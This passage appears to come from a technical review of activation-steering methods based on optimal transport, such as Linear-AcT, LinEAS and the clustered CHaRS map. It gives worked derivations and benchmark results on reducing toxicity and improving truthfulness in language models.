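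Storing both functions for every neuron would take too much memory, so the main version, Linear-AcT, fits a straight line. It sorts both lists, pairs their values in order and finds the least-squares line through the pairs:

T(x) = ωx + β, where ω = Σ(a₍ᵢ₎ − m_a)(b₍ᵢ₎ − m_b) / Σ(a₍ᵢ₎ − m_a)² and β = m_b − ωm_a

Here a₍ᵢ₎ and b₍ᵢ₎ are the i-th smallest values in the source and target lists, and m_a and m_b are the means of those lists. For the source values 0, 2 and 4 and the target values 5, 6 and 10, this gives the line 1.25x + 4.5 from the earlier example.

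This slope is the Gaussian slope multiplied by the correlation between the two sorted lists. In the example the correlation is 0.94, and because it is below 1, the edited values are slightly less spread out than the target. Rodríguez and colleagues find that most activations have single-peaked distributions, for which a line is a reasonable fit. They leave distributions with several peaks to later work.

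A simpler version, Mean-AcT, fixes the slope at 1 and only adds the difference of means, m_b − m_a, to each neuron. *One Vector or Many?* notes that the clustered map of Abdullaev and colleagues also reduces to this shift when there is only one cluster.

Linear-AcT stores two numbers per neuron, or about 120,000 numbers for all of Gemma2-2B. If the map applies to every value, engineers can merge it into a neighbouring linear step of the model, so steering takes no extra computation.

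### Leaving extreme values alone

A few hundred examples include few extreme values, so the fitted line is least reliable for those values. For this reason, AcT moves only values within the source range when it is used to remove a behaviour. It moves every value when it is used to add one.

The limit reduces the risk of an extreme edit, but it creates a jump. If the source examples range from 0 to 4 and the line is 1.25x + 4.5, a value of 4 moves to 9.5 but a value of 4.1 stays at 4.1. The combined rule no longer preserves order, so it is not an optimal transport map even in one dimension.

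Averaging over tokens makes the limit tighter than it looks. In the earlier example of independent tokens with a standard deviation of 2, averages over 16 tokens have a standard deviation of only 0.5. If these averages follow a bell curve, 500 of them will typically extend about 1.5 to either side of the mean. During generation, steering acts on individual tokens, and about 45% of their values would fall outside that range and stay unchanged. Values within a real sentence are usually related, which makes the averages vary more and the excluded share smaller, but even the full move at strength 1 can leave many values unchanged.

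### Fitting one layer after another

An edit at one layer changes which map the next layer needs. Suppose one neuron averages 0 on toxic text and 5 on non-toxic text, and the next layer passes its value on unchanged. If researchers fit both layers' maps on the unsteered model, each map adds 5, and the toxic average becomes 10 instead of 5.

AcT fits the maps in sequence to avoid this. It fits the first layer's map, runs the examples again with that map switched on, fits the second layer's map to the new activations, and continues through the model. In the example, the second layer would already receive an average of 5 and need no further shift. Rodríguez and colleagues report that fitting the maps in sequence steers the model more effectively than fitting them all at once.

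Their formal definition, however, passes both the source and the target sentences through the fitted maps. In the example, this raises the target average from 5 to 10 before the second fit, so the second map adds another 5 after all. The range limit prevents this only for target values outside the source range. The later maps would then aim at activations that the unsteered model does not compute on non-toxic text, which departs from the transport definition.

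### Earlier methods as special cases

Rodríguez and colleagues show that many earlier steering methods also apply a linear function to each neuron's activation and differ in how they choose its slope and constant. Contrastive activation addition (CAA) adds the difference of means, as does ITI-M, a version of inference-time intervention, at selected attention heads. Another version, ITI-C, adds a direction taken from a linear classifier. Det0 and AurA target neurons that respond to the unwanted behaviour. Det0 sets their activations to a constant, and AurA scales them down.

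| Method | Slope ω | Constant β |
|---|---|---|
| Det0 | 0 | Target mean |
| AurA | Closer to 0 the better the neuron separates source from target | 0 |
| Activation addition (Turner and colleagues) | 1 | Difference between two prompts |
| CAA, ITI-M and Mean-AcT | 1 | Difference of means |
| ITI-C | 1 | Direction from a linear classifier |
| Linear-AcT | Fitted to sorted values | Fitted to sorted values |

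The table shows that these methods share a form, but not that they all solve a transport problem. AurA, for example, sets a neuron's slope by how well the neuron classifies text, and its formula does not ensure that the edited values match the target distribution. The contrast vectors from *Representation Engineering*, which also appear in the original comparison, change with every input, so they do not define one fixed line.

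Rodríguez and colleagues also argue that AcT's strength setting is more meaningful because it moves an activation part of the way from x to T(x), while earlier methods multiply the added vector by an unbounded number. When the slope is 1, the two operations are the same, since (1 − α)x + α(x + β) = x + αβ. The strength in Mean-AcT has a clear meaning because β is the full difference between the means, which is also true of CAA. The remaining differences are practical, as CAA uses the last token and searches for the best layer, whereas Mean-AcT averages over tokens and edits many layers in sequence.

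### What separate maps miss

Treating each neuron separately ignores how neurons vary together. Suppose two neurons vary independently in the source, each with variance 1, and in the target each still has variance 1 but their correlation is 0.8. Neither neuron's spread differs between source and target, so the per-neuron map is only a shift. The full Gaussian map adds the same shift but also multiplies deviations from the source mean by

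A = [0.89, 0.45; 0.45, 0.89]

which is the square root of the target's covariance matrix.

If both neurons are 1 above their source means, the full map moves them to 1.34 above their target means. If one is 1 above and the other 1 below, the full map moves them to 0.45 above and 0.45 below, because these two neurons are rarely far apart in the target. The per-neuron map leaves each neuron 1 away from its target mean in both cases. Along the direction in which one neuron rises and the other falls, the activations it produces have a standard deviation of 1, compared with 0.45 in the target. About 18% of them lie more than three target standard deviations from the centre in that direction, while 0.3% of the target's own activations do. AcT can therefore keep every neuron within its normal range and still produce combinations of values that seldom occur in the model.

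In the per-neuron map, each line has a slope of zero or more. Without the range limit, the whole map is therefore the gradient of a convex function and its Monge gap is zero, which means that no other map produces the same distribution with less movement. However, that distribution is not the target.

The outcome also depends on the choice of axes. If we rotated the two axes in the example by 45 degrees, the new coordinates would be uncorrelated in both distributions, with variances of 1.8 and 0.2 in the target. Separate lines with slopes of 1.34 and 0.45 would then reproduce the full map exactly. AcT uses the model's own neurons as axes, and the transport definition gives no reason to expect these to be the right ones.

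### Toxicity and truthfulness

Rodríguez and colleagues tested AcT on Gemma2-2B and Llama3-8B with 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, repeating each measurement five times. For each method, they chose the best type of layer and the strength that gave the lowest toxicity while raising perplexity on Wikipedia by less than 1.

| Method | Gemma2-2B: toxic | Perplexity | MMLU | Llama3-8B: toxic | Perplexity | MMLU |
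|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 4.17% | 13.98 | 53.1% | 5.80% | 9.06 | 65.3% |
| Activation addition | 3.96% | 14.69 | 53.0% | 5.57% | 9.71 | 65.5% |
| AurA | 2.12% | 14.18 | 53.0% | 1.90% | 9.52 | 65.5% |
| ITI-C | 0.74% | 14.90 | 52.6% | 1.60% | 9.48 | 64.7% |
| Mean-AcT | 0.54% | 14.21 | 51.6% | 1.38% | 9.56 | 64.7% |
| Linear-AcT | 0.56% | 14.79 | 51.3% | 1.35% | 9.56 | 64.5% |

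The two versions of AcT removed toxicity equally well. With 1,000 prompts, a rate of 0.54% is about five toxic continuations, so the difference of 0.02 percentage points on Gemma is too small to be meaningful. Linear-AcT's fitted slopes should correct for the different spreads of toxic and non-toxic activations, but this did not help here. On Gemma, Linear-AcT raised Wikipedia perplexity by 0.81, compared with 0.23 for the plain shift. Its generated text was also less predictable to a separate model, with a perplexity of 7.99 instead of 7.59. On Llama, the two versions had nearly the same side effects, but a judge model classified 6.68% of the continuations as toxic with Linear-AcT and 5.60% with the shift.

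ITI-C compares better with the AcT methods when MMLU is considered alongside toxicity. On Gemma, it lost 0.5 points on MMLU, while the AcT methods lost 1.5 and 1.8. Its toxicity rate was 0.2 points above theirs, which is less than the standard deviation of Mean-AcT's results across the five runs. The methods might have ranked differently if the limit had been on MMLU instead of perplexity.

The slopes did help on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that people often answer with misconceptions. MC1 is the share of questions on which the model gives the best answer the highest probability, and MC2 is the share of probability it gives to the true answers. The researchers chose each baseline's strength so that its MMLU score would be close to AcT's.

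| Method | Gemma2-2B: MC1 | MC2 | MMLU | Llama3-8B: MC1 | MC2 | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 21.05% | 32.80% | 53.10% | 25.46% | 40.27% | 65.35% |
| ITI-C | 24.53% | 37.06% | 51.39% | 30.11% | 45.41% | 64.71% |
| Mean-AcT | 25.07% | 38.68% | 51.81% | 32.88% | 48.23% | 64.83% |
| Linear-AcT | 26.00% | 40.17% | 51.47% | 33.22% | 48.69% | 64.78% |

Most of the improvement comes from the shift. On Gemma, Mean-AcT gains 4.0 points on MC1 and the fitted slopes add another 0.9, with a 0.3-point drop on MMLU. On Llama, the slopes add 0.3 points, which is within the variation between runs.

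### Does strength 1 work best?

At strength 1, the map moves activations the full distance, so Rodríguez and colleagues predict that steering should work best there, with no need to search for a strength. Both versions of AcT did work best at 1 in the toxicity and truthfulness tests. ITI-C worked best at 8 and 3 for toxicity, and at 2 on both models for truthfulness. However, the toxicity test is a weak check of the prediction for Linear-AcT on Gemma, because perplexity at strength 1 was already close to the permitted limit.

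A test of adding topics to text covered a wider range of strengths. For each of seven concepts, including football, clouds and churches, the researchers took 700 sentences that contained the concept and 700 that did not. They generated 500 sentences with Gemma2-2B at each strength and used a judge model to estimate the probability that the concept was present. With Linear-AcT, the median probability peaked at 0.87 at a strength of about 1, where the text had an acceptable perplexity of 8.5. Stronger steering quickly made the text worse and the concept rarer. Mean-AcT peaked at a strength of about 2.5, and ITI-C reached a similar result to Linear-AcT at about 5.

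Rodríguez and colleagues conclude that the plain shift is a poorer approximation of the transport map. Linear-AcT may peak near strength 1 partly because its output matches the target there and partly because its map soon breaks down at higher strengths. At strength α, the slope of the edit is 1 + α(ω − 1). If ω is 0.5, the slope is 0.5 at strength 1, 0 at strength 2 and −0.5 at strength 3. Strength 2 therefore gives every activation the same value on that neuron, and strength 3 reverses their order. A plain shift has a slope of 1 at every strength, so raising the strength only moves activations further.

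The prediction also held for two image generators, Stable Diffusion XL and FLUX. At strength 1, Linear-AcT raised the share of Stable Diffusion images in a requested style from about 12% to about 95%, while the images kept about 80% of their similarity to the original prompt. It also removed objects that the models tend to draw when prompted to leave them out, such as a pink elephant. ITI-C's best strength for styles was 2 on one generator and 1 on the other. Linear-AcT's default strength of 1 is convenient because it needs no tuning, though the reason it works is uncertain.

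### Training all the layers together

AcT fits each map without regard to its effect on later layers. LinEAS, the 2025 method to which *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* later added gates, keeps the lines but trains all of them at once. It minimizes

the sum over layers and neurons of (1/n) Σ(a′₍ᵢ₎ − b₍ᵢ₎)² + γ × penalty

where a′₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest source value while the maps are running, b₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest target value and n is the number of examples in each set. The first term is the squared Wasserstein distance for one neuron, added up over the model. Gradient descent adjusts every slope and constant together, so a map at an early layer can change to improve the match at a later one.

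This loss does not measure how far the maps move activations, so LinEAS matches distributions without optimising for the least-cost map. At a single layer, the earlier lines 1.25x + 4.5 and −1.25x + 9.5 get the same score. LinEAS's optional penalty on |ω − 1| and |β| does favour the first line, whose penalty is 4.75, compared with 11.75 for the second.

Like AcT, the sum of one-dimensional distances ignores correlations between neurons. In the example with a correlation of 0.8, it is zero after the plain shift, while the full squared Wasserstein distance is still 0.42. Even so, according to *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026), which restates the method, the sum gave a more robust estimate of the loss and better steering than a Sinkhorn divergence, which compares whole activation vectors using smoothed transport plans. Including correlations in the objective does not help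 if the data are too scarce to estimate them.

### Results with 32 sentences per set

*LinEAS* compares the methods when each has only 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences. It tests them on RealToxicityPrompts and TET, a harder set of prompts. The baselines include CAA applied either at one middle layer or at every layer, a ReFT edit of the kind that did well in AxBench, and a prompt with an instruction to avoid toxic language. Another baseline trains low-rank adapters by reinforcement learning, with a toxicity classifier providing the reward.

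| Method | Gemma2-2B: toxic | Toxic on TET | Perplexity | MMLU | Qwen-1.5B: toxic | Toxic on TET | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 4.00% | 13.39% | 14.79 | 53.03% | 3.00% | 23.09% | 13.67 | 60.95% |
| Prompt | 4.60% | 12.32% | 14.81 | 53.18% | 4.07% | 21.02% | 13.65 | 60.96% |
| CAA, one layer | 4.93% | 14.04% | 14.88 | 51.49% | 2.86% | 23.33% | 13.69 | 60.47% |
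| CAA, every layer | 0.80% | 2.44% | 23.52 | 26.86% | 1.15% | 5.77% | 19.30 | 37.67% |
| ReFT | 2.85% | 11.15% | 19.93 | 48.99% | 2.57% | 18.17% | 15.58 | 58.84% |
| ITI-C | 1.17% | 7.15% | 14.00 | 52.78% | 1.87% | 18.16% | 12.39 | 60.88% |
| Linear-AcT | 1.60% | 7.76% | 14.78 | 52.43% | 1.50% | 13.88% | 13.88 | 60.09% |
| LinEAS | 0.73% | 4.02% | 15.46 | 52.22% | 1.07% | 12.70% | 14.10 | 59.97% |
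| Reinforcement learning | 0.83% | 3.47% | 15.38 | 52.56% | 1.07% | 7.94% | 13.70 | 60.78% |

Applying CAA at every layer gives the lowest toxicity on TET in both models, but it severely damages them. Gemma's MMLU score falls to 26.86%, little better than guessing. One likely cause is that CAA adds the same shift again at every layer, as in the example where the average ends up at 10. Applying CAA at a single layer has almost no effect.

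LinEAS is the best of the methods that edit activations and leave the model usable. On Gemma it leaves about half as much toxicity as Linear-AcT, with a loss of 0.2 points on MMLU and a rise of 0.7 in perplexity. On Qwen its lead is small. Reinforcement learning does about as well on Gemma and clearly better on the harder Qwen prompts, with smaller side effects, but it has an advantage because its reward came from the same classifier that scored part of the test. Training took 5,940 seconds for reinforcement learning, 564 for LinEAS, 16 for Linear-AcT and 4 for ITI-C.

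The table reports each method at its best location in the model, and the ranking changes when all methods use the same location. At the attention output, LinEAS left Gemma with 2.10% toxic continuations, compared with 1.60% for Linear-AcT and 1.17% for ITI-C. At the normalization layers, Linear-AcT raised Qwen's toxicity on TET from 23.09% to 25.51%, while LinEAS lowered it to 12.70%. Joint training can therefore reduce toxicity at a location where separate fitting increases it, but it does not outperform separate fitting at every location.

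A second truthfulness test varied the amount of data. The source examples were questions followed by wrong answers, and the target examples were questions followed by correct answers. The researchers tested each map on questions they had not used to fit it.

| Method | Examples per set | Gemma2-2B: MC1 | MC2 | MMLU | Qwen-1.5B: MC1 | MC2 | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | none | 21.18% | 33.05% | 53.03% | 30.23% | 43.70% | 60.95% |
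| Linear-AcT | 32 | 24.94% | 40.95% | 27.59% | 27.22% | 42.64% | 32.10% |
| LinEAS | 32 | 24.21% | 38.09% | 52.08% | 32.26% | 46.07% | 60.34% |
| Linear-AcT | 1,024 | 25.65% | 39.73% | 51.40% | 32.90% | 47.17% | 60.17% |
| LinEAS | 1,024 | 23.82% | 37.80% | 52.37% | 31.77% | 45.31% | 60.41% |

With 32 examples, Linear-AcT nearly destroys both models' knowledge. Each neuron's map has only two parameters and is easy to fit, but there are tens of thousands of maps, and each layer's errors carry into the next. With 1,024 examples, the damage largely disappears and Linear-AcT improves truthfulness more than LinEAS, which gains nothing from the extra examples. Joint training, as in LinEAS, seems most useful when data are scarce.

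### Steering 1% of the neurons

With a large weight, the LinEAS penalty leaves most neurons unedited. A second version groups the neurons by layer and can leave whole layers unedited.

On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fitted to 32 sentences, the researchers raised the penalty until only about 1% of the neurons were still edited. Toxicity stayed about as low as when all the neurons were edited, while perplexity and MMLU improved. With 1,024 sentences, they could keep edits on between 1% and 5% of the neurons. Training for 100 steps had little effect on toxicity, 1,000 steps worked well, and 10,000 steps gradually damaged the model.

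The result is evidence against matching every neuron's distribution as a goal in itself. Directly correcting the other 99% of neurons added side effects and no visible benefit, though edits at earlier layers can still change those neurons. A neuron's distribution can differ between toxic and non-toxic text for reasons largely unrelated to toxicity, such as the subjects people are rude about, and the transport constraint requires the map to correct those differences too. When Gemma2-2B was steered towards five different topics, strong group penalties repeatedly selected the same few layers.

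### Combining two concepts

If steering maps work as separate controls, engineers should be able to apply two together. To test this, the researchers had a larger Gemma model write 50 sentences about each of five concepts (day, night, elephant, football and fishing) and 50 about generic situations. They fitted a map from the generic sentences to each concept, then applied two maps in turn at every layer while Gemma2-2B continued "Once upon a time". A judge model checked 200 continuations for the concepts.

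| Average probability | Linear-AcT | LinEAS | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| The concept appears, one map | 0.82 | 0.73 | not reported |
| A given concept appears, two maps | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| Both concepts appear, two maps | 0.013 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

The LinEAS figure for both concepts is from the version with sparsity penalties; without them it was 0.16. Linear-AcT does better than LinEAS with one concept but fails almost completely with two, often producing broken sentences. LinEAS does much better with two, though four out of five continuations still lack at least one of the concepts.

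Affine maps for different concepts interfere with each other even if the concepts are unrelated. Suppose a neuron's activations on generic text have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The first concept has mean 4 and standard deviation 0.5, so its map is 0.5x + 4. The second has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, so its map is 0.5x. Applying the first and then the second gives 0.25x + 2, which halves the shift towards the first concept, because the second map was defined for generic activations but is applied to steered ones. If both maps only shifted activations, the shifts would add. A sparse map for the second concept would also avoid the problem if this neuron mattered little for that concept, because it would leave the neuron unchanged.

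### Masked diffusion language models

The models discussed so far write from left to right. A masked diffusion language model starts with blanks and fills them in over several steps, in an order that can vary. Lek and colleagues (2026) apply transport to these models in *An Optimal Transport View of Activation Steering In Masked Diffusion Models*. They fit an affine map from activations under one set of prompts to activations under a contrasting set, matching both the means and the second moments, which describe spread. They report that this improved instruction-following accuracy across LLaDA-Instruct, LLaDA 1.5 and Dream-Instruct, with gains such as 6.5 to 11.9 percentage points, and did not slow generation. A comparison with the shift alone, as in the tests of Mean-AcT, would be needed to separate the contribution of the second moments from that of the shift.

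Lek and colleagues also treat earlier methods as special cases, including directional ablation, which removes an activation's component along one direction r. If r has length 1, the edit multiplies the activation by I − rrᵀ, where I is the identity matrix. This matrix usually mixes neurons, in which case AcT cannot express the edit because it fits a separate line for each neuron. The matrix is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues, so the edit is an optimal transport map to the distribution it produces, though that may not be the desired distribution.

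Diffusion models also allow control over the order in which positions are filled, which left-to-right models do not. *Token Commitment as a Control Surface for Steering Masked Diffusion Generation* (2026) points out that activation edits change what the model predicts at a given step, but the sampler must also choose this order. A transport map between activation distributions does not specify it.

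## Transport that depends on the input, and what it adds to a plain shift

A per-neuron map applies the same linear function to a neuron's value whatever kind of toxic text the activation comes from. But toxic comments include insults, threats and obscenity, and if these occupy different regions of activation space, the best way to move an activation may differ between regions. Abdullaev and colleagues designed their clustered map, concept heterogeneity-aware representation steering (CHaRS), for this case and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026.

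### Clusters, a plan and a mix of shifts

CHaRS treats the source and the target as mixtures of Gaussians. An exact treatment would need a covariance matrix for every cluster, which is hard to estimate from limited data. Abdullaev and colleagues therefore assume that paired clusters have the same covariance, so the best map between each pair is a shift. They also tried giving each cluster its own spread for each neuron, but this did not improve results.

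The first step is to split each set of activations into clusters with k-means. This algorithm assigns every point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats. Each cluster then has a centre and a weight equal to its share of the points.

The second step pairs the clusters. If a_i is a source centre and b_j a target centre, the method looks for the transport plan P that minimizes

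Σ P_ij ‖a_i − b_j‖² + ε Σ P_ij log P_ij

where the cluster weights fix the row and column totals of P. The first term is the usual transport cost. The second is an entropy penalty, which spreads each source cluster over several target clusters. A small ε gives a sharp plan, close to the cheapest one. A very large ε gives the independent plan, which divides every source cluster among the targets in proportion to their weights.

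Sinkhorn iterations find this plan quickly. They start from a table with entries exp(−‖a_i − b_j‖²/ε), which are largest for the closest pairs. They rescale the rows to the correct totals, then the columns. Rescaling the columns changes the row totals, so they repeat both steps until the table stops changing.

Suppose the source clusters are at 0 and 4, with weights 0.75 and 0.25, and the target clusters are at 6 and 10, with weights of 0.5 each. The four costs are 36, 100, 4 and 36. With ε set to their median, 36, the iterations settle on this plan:

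| | To 6 | To 10 |
|---|---|---|
| From 0 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| From 4 | 0.08 | 0.17 |

Barycentric projection turns the plan into one shift D_i per source cluster. The cluster at 0 has an average destination of 7.78, so its shift is 7.78. The cluster at 4 has an average destination of 8.65, so its shift is 4.65.

During generation, CHaRS replaces an activation x with

x + α Σ w_i(x) D_i

The routing weights w_i(x) add up to 1 and favour the clusters nearest to x. In the released code, each one is proportional to

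p_i × exp(−‖x − a_i‖² / (σ h(x)))

where p_i is the cluster's weight and h(x) is the median squared distance from x to the source centres. The bandwidth σ controls how strongly the nearest clusters dominate. Because the shifts blend smoothly, two nearby activations move in similar ways, even on either side of a boundary between clusters.

### Toxicity and image style

For toxicity, Abdullaev and colleagues fitted CHaRS one layer after another, as AcT does, and compared it with Linear-AcT on 1,000 prompts.

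| Model and method | Toxic, by classifier | Toxic, by a judge model | Perplexity on Wikipedia | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B, unsteered | 2.93% | 10.77% | 14.40 | 53.0% |
| Gemma2-2B, Linear-AcT | 0.67% | 4.60% | 14.62 | 51.8% |
| Gemma2-2B, CHaRS | 0.53% | 3.63% | 15.06 | 50.7% |
| Llama3-8B, unsteered | 4.80% | 14.60% | 9.17 | 65.5% |
| Llama3-8B, Linear-AcT | 1.93% | 7.73% | 9.32 | 64.6% |
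| Llama3-8B, CHaRS | 1.23% | 4.80% | 9.85 | 64.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, unsteered | 3.43% | 10.27% | 10.13 | 74.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Linear-AcT | 1.80% | 6.10% | 10.36 | 73.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CHaRS | 1.03% | 4.97% | 10.61 | 73.4% |

CHaRS left less toxicity than Linear-AcT on all three models, though on Gemma the gap is about the size of the variation between runs. Abdullaev and colleagues report slightly higher perplexity and slightly lower MMLU with CHaRS than with Linear-AcT on every model, though they write that CHaRS does not degrade general ability relative to Linear-AcT. On Gemma, MMLU fell by 2.3 points with CHaRS and 1.3 with Linear-AcT. Some of the drop in toxicity may therefore come from a stronger edit. In separate tests on chat models, adding the CHaRS shifts lowered average scores on general benchmarks by 5 to 19 points, within a point of the drop from adding a plain shift.

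A variant called CHaRS-PCT keeps only the main directions in which the cluster shifts differ from one another. Its toxicity rates were similar to those of CHaRS, and its scores from the judge model were slightly better on all three models.

The image tests used the generator FLUX.1. Abdullaev and colleagues took 512 captions as the source and the same captions with style words added as the target, then generated images from 60 new captions. For the "cyberpunk" style, CHaRS had its strongest effect at a strength of 0.8, and similarity to the original caption stayed steady. Linear-AcT needed higher strengths, and similarity fell as the style became more pronounced.

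In a survey, 44 people compared pairs of images from the two methods. They preferred CHaRS 79% of the time for the sketch style and 54% of the time for the cyberpunk style. The cyberpunk figure has a standard deviation of 3.4 points, so it is not clearly different from an even split. For matching the caption, they preferred CHaRS 63% of the time with sketch images and 60% with cyberpunk images. Steering can still change an image's content. In one example, stronger steering turned the horses in a street scene into cars.

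The toxicity and image tests do not include a comparison with a plain shift. Linear-AcT is not a substitute, since Rodríguez and colleagues found that it removed no more toxicity than Mean-AcT, which only adds the difference of means.

### The shifts always average to the difference of means

In October 2026 Illia Makarov examined this gap in *One Vector or Many?*. The starting point is an identity that holds for every transport plan between the clusters:

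Σ p_i D_i = μ_target − μ_source

The shifts D_i, weighted by p_i, add up to the difference of means. Each D_i is the average destination of cluster i minus its centre a_i. Multiplying the average destination by p_i gives Σ_j P_ij b_j, the destinations weighted by the amounts sent. In the sum over all source clusters, each target centre b_j is weighted by its column total, which is the target cluster's weight, so the sum is the target mean. The source centres, weighted by p_i, add up to the source mean, and subtracting this from the target mean gives the result.

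In the example, the source mean is 1 and the target mean is 8, so the difference is 7.

| Plan | Shift of the cluster at 0 | Shift of the cluster at 4 | Average, weighted 0.75 and 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest | 7.33 | 6 | 7 |
| Sinkhorn with ε = 36 | 7.78 | 4.65 | 7 |
| Independent | 8 | 4 | 7 |

The optimal plan sends two thirds of the first cluster to 6 and one third to 10, and all of the second cluster to 10. Under the independent plan, each cluster's points land at 8 on average.

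The plan therefore only divides a fixed total among the clusters. A clustered map can differ from the difference of means only for activations whose routing weights differ from the cluster weights. If an activation's routing weights equal the cluster weights, 0.75 and 0.25, it moves by exactly 7 under any plan. If an activation close to the second cluster has routing weights of 0.1 and 0.9, it moves by 6.13 under the optimal plan and by 4.4 under the independent plan.

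### At default settings, CHaRS is close to a plain shift

Makarov tested how far the routing weights depart in practice, using Gemma-2-2B and IBM's Granite-3.1-2B, and estimated the maps from 2,000 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic online comments. Each model then continued 3,000 toxic prompts by up to 50 tokens, always choosing the most likely next token. The main measure is the average toxicity probability that the classifier toxic-bert assigns to the continuations.

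The CHaRS paper does not state its settings for toxicity, so Makarov took them from the released code: four clusters on each side, a bandwidth of 1, and ε equal to the median cost. The code averages each comment's activations over all its tokens before clustering, but steering acts on single tokens. These averages lie close together and far from any single token, so a token is almost equally far from all four cluster centres. For a typical token, the largest distance factor was 1.11 to 1.29 times the smallest. The routing weights stayed near the cluster weights, and the average move differed from the difference of means by at most 2.7% of its length.

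The generated text was also similar. When each map was applied at one layer at strength 2, CHaRS and the difference of means produced identical continuations for 54% of prompts on Gemma and 46% on Granite. No difference in toxicity was statistically significant.

Makarov also ran CHaRS at every layer with the original code and compared it with Mean-AcT. The comparison used equivalence tests, because failing to find a difference can mean only that a test is too weak. Two methods count as equivalent only if a 90% interval for their difference lies inside a margin chosen beforehand, which was 10% for toxicity and 2% for perplexity. CHaRS was equivalent to Mean-AcT in all eight tests, which covered two models, two strengths and two measures. The largest estimated differences were 3.1% in toxicity and 0.3% in perplexity.

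These runs also showed no advantage for CHaRS over Linear-AcT, unlike the original experiments, which they may not reproduce exactly. Steering every layer raised Gemma's perplexity on human-written text by about 25%, whereas published studies report increases of 1.5% to 7.2% on Wikipedia text. Makarov also did not test Llama3-8B or Qwen2.5-7B, on which CHaRS had its largest lead over Linear-AcT. The results also depend on how the map is fitted. When Makarov fitted the default map on the last token of each comment, it left 34% less toxicity on Granite at strength 3 than a difference of means fitted the same way.

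### A sharper map does better at high strength

The identity indicates how to build a map that can differ from a plain shift. Makarov clustered individual tokens instead of whole comments, used 32 clusters, sharpened the plan by setting ε to a hundredth of the median cost, and reduced the bandwidth σ to 0.1. Among the nearer half of the clusters, the distance factors can differ by a factor of at most e^(1/σ), which is 2.7 at σ = 1 and about 22,000 at σ = 0.1.

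The table compares four maps with a plain shift by the difference of means. It compares toxicity with the map and the shift at equal strength, and perplexity with the shift's strength set so that its toxicity matches the map's. Negative values mean the map does better.

| Map | Gemma: toxicity, strength 2 | Toxicity, strength 3 | Perplexity, strength 3 | Granite: toxicity, strength 2 | Toxicity, strength 3 | Perplexity, strength 3 |
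|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHaRS defaults | +5% | +2% | −1.4% | +1% | +1% | −0.3% |
| Sharp, 32 clusters | −16% | −39% | −7.2% | −29% | −61% | −12.5% |
| Sharp, 4 clusters | −16% | −31% | −2.9% | −1% | −18% | +1.9% |
| Nearly constant | −22% | −30% | −2.0% | −14% | −29% | −7.5% |

At strength 3, refitting the 32-cluster map with different random starts for k-means gave 37–39% less toxicity than the plain shift on Gemma and 51–61% less on Granite. The absolute gains are smaller than these percentages suggest, because the plain shift had already removed 76–85% of the toxicity. Out of 3,000 continuations, the number with a toxicity score of at least 0.5 fell from 50 to 26 on Gemma and from 128 to 30 on Granite.

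At equal strength, the 32-cluster map makes text somewhat less fluent than the plain shift does. On Granite at strength 3, its median perplexity is 17% higher. But to remove as much toxicity, the plain shift needs a strength of about 3.7 on Gemma and 4.4 on Granite, which makes its text less fluent than the clustered map's. Both methods reduce fluency at high strength. On non-toxic prompts, strength 3 raised perplexity by 25% on Gemma and 37% on Granite with the clustered map, and by 23% and 28% with the plain shift.

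The advantage appears only at strengths well above 1. At strength 1, where a transport map should place the source activations on the target distribution, the 32-cluster map left 4% less toxicity on Gemma and 6% less on Granite, and neither difference was significant. At strength 3, activations move three times as far as the transport plan specifies, so the gain is not evidence that matching the target distribution works better.

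The choice of classifier also affects the result. Toxic-bert learned from the same collection of comments that Makarov used to fit the maps, so a map may remove exactly what this classifier detects. Two other classifiers, one trained on offensive tweets and one on ToxiGen, a dataset of implicit hate speech, give smaller gains for the 32-cluster map:

| Classifier | Gemma, strength 2 | Gemma, strength 3 | Granite, strength 2 | Granite, strength 3 |
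|---|---|---|---|---|
| toxic-bert | −16% | −39% | −29% | −61% |
| Offensive tweets | −3% | −9% | −7% | −18% |
| ToxiGen | −12% | −21% | −28% | −56% |

On Granite, every difference is significant. On Gemma, the tweet classifier confirms the gain only at strength 3, and the ToxiGen differences are not significant at either strength. The map may mainly remove profanity and slurs, which were also common in the clusters with the longest shifts.

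### Is it the dependence on the input?

The nearly constant map makes the 32-cluster result harder to interpret. This map uses the same clusters and sharp plan, but with a bandwidth of 10 and without the cluster weights p_i in the routing. Every cluster then counts about equally, so every token moves by almost the same vector. In the example, this vector would be the plain average of 7.33 and 6, which is 6.67 instead of 7. On both models, the map still left about 30% less toxicity at strength 3 than the difference of means did. Its vector is 4% to 10% longer along the difference of means and points in a slightly different direction.

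Much of the clustered map's gain could therefore come from a better single vector. On Granite at strength 3, the 32-cluster map removed more toxicity than the nearly constant map, and the difference was 32% of the toxicity that remains after the plain shift. On Gemma, the two maps did not differ clearly in toxicity, though the 32-cluster map produced more fluent text at matched toxicity. The maps differ in both bandwidth and weighting, so even the Granite result does not isolate the effect of treating tokens differently.

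The 32-cluster map moves words that are common in toxic comments only 1% to 6% further along the difference of means than the plain shift does, and it moves function words and punctuation 11% to 17% less. It also moves each token sideways by 0.3 to 0.4 times the length of the difference of means. Most of the largest clusters contain function words and other frequent words, so the clustering seems to sort tokens by their role in the text more than by kind of toxicity.

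The plan had to be sharp. When Makarov kept the narrow routing but set ε back to the median cost, the text broke down into repeated fragments at strength 3. The share of distinct four-word sequences fell from about 0.9 to 0.53 on Gemma and 0.63 on Granite. Perplexity did not reveal this on Gemma because it fell as the text became more repetitive. With a less sharp plan, narrow routing may remove the differences between clusters along with the toxicity, just as the independent plan in the example sends the clusters at 0 and 4 to the same point, 8. Makarov offers a similar explanation but did not test it.

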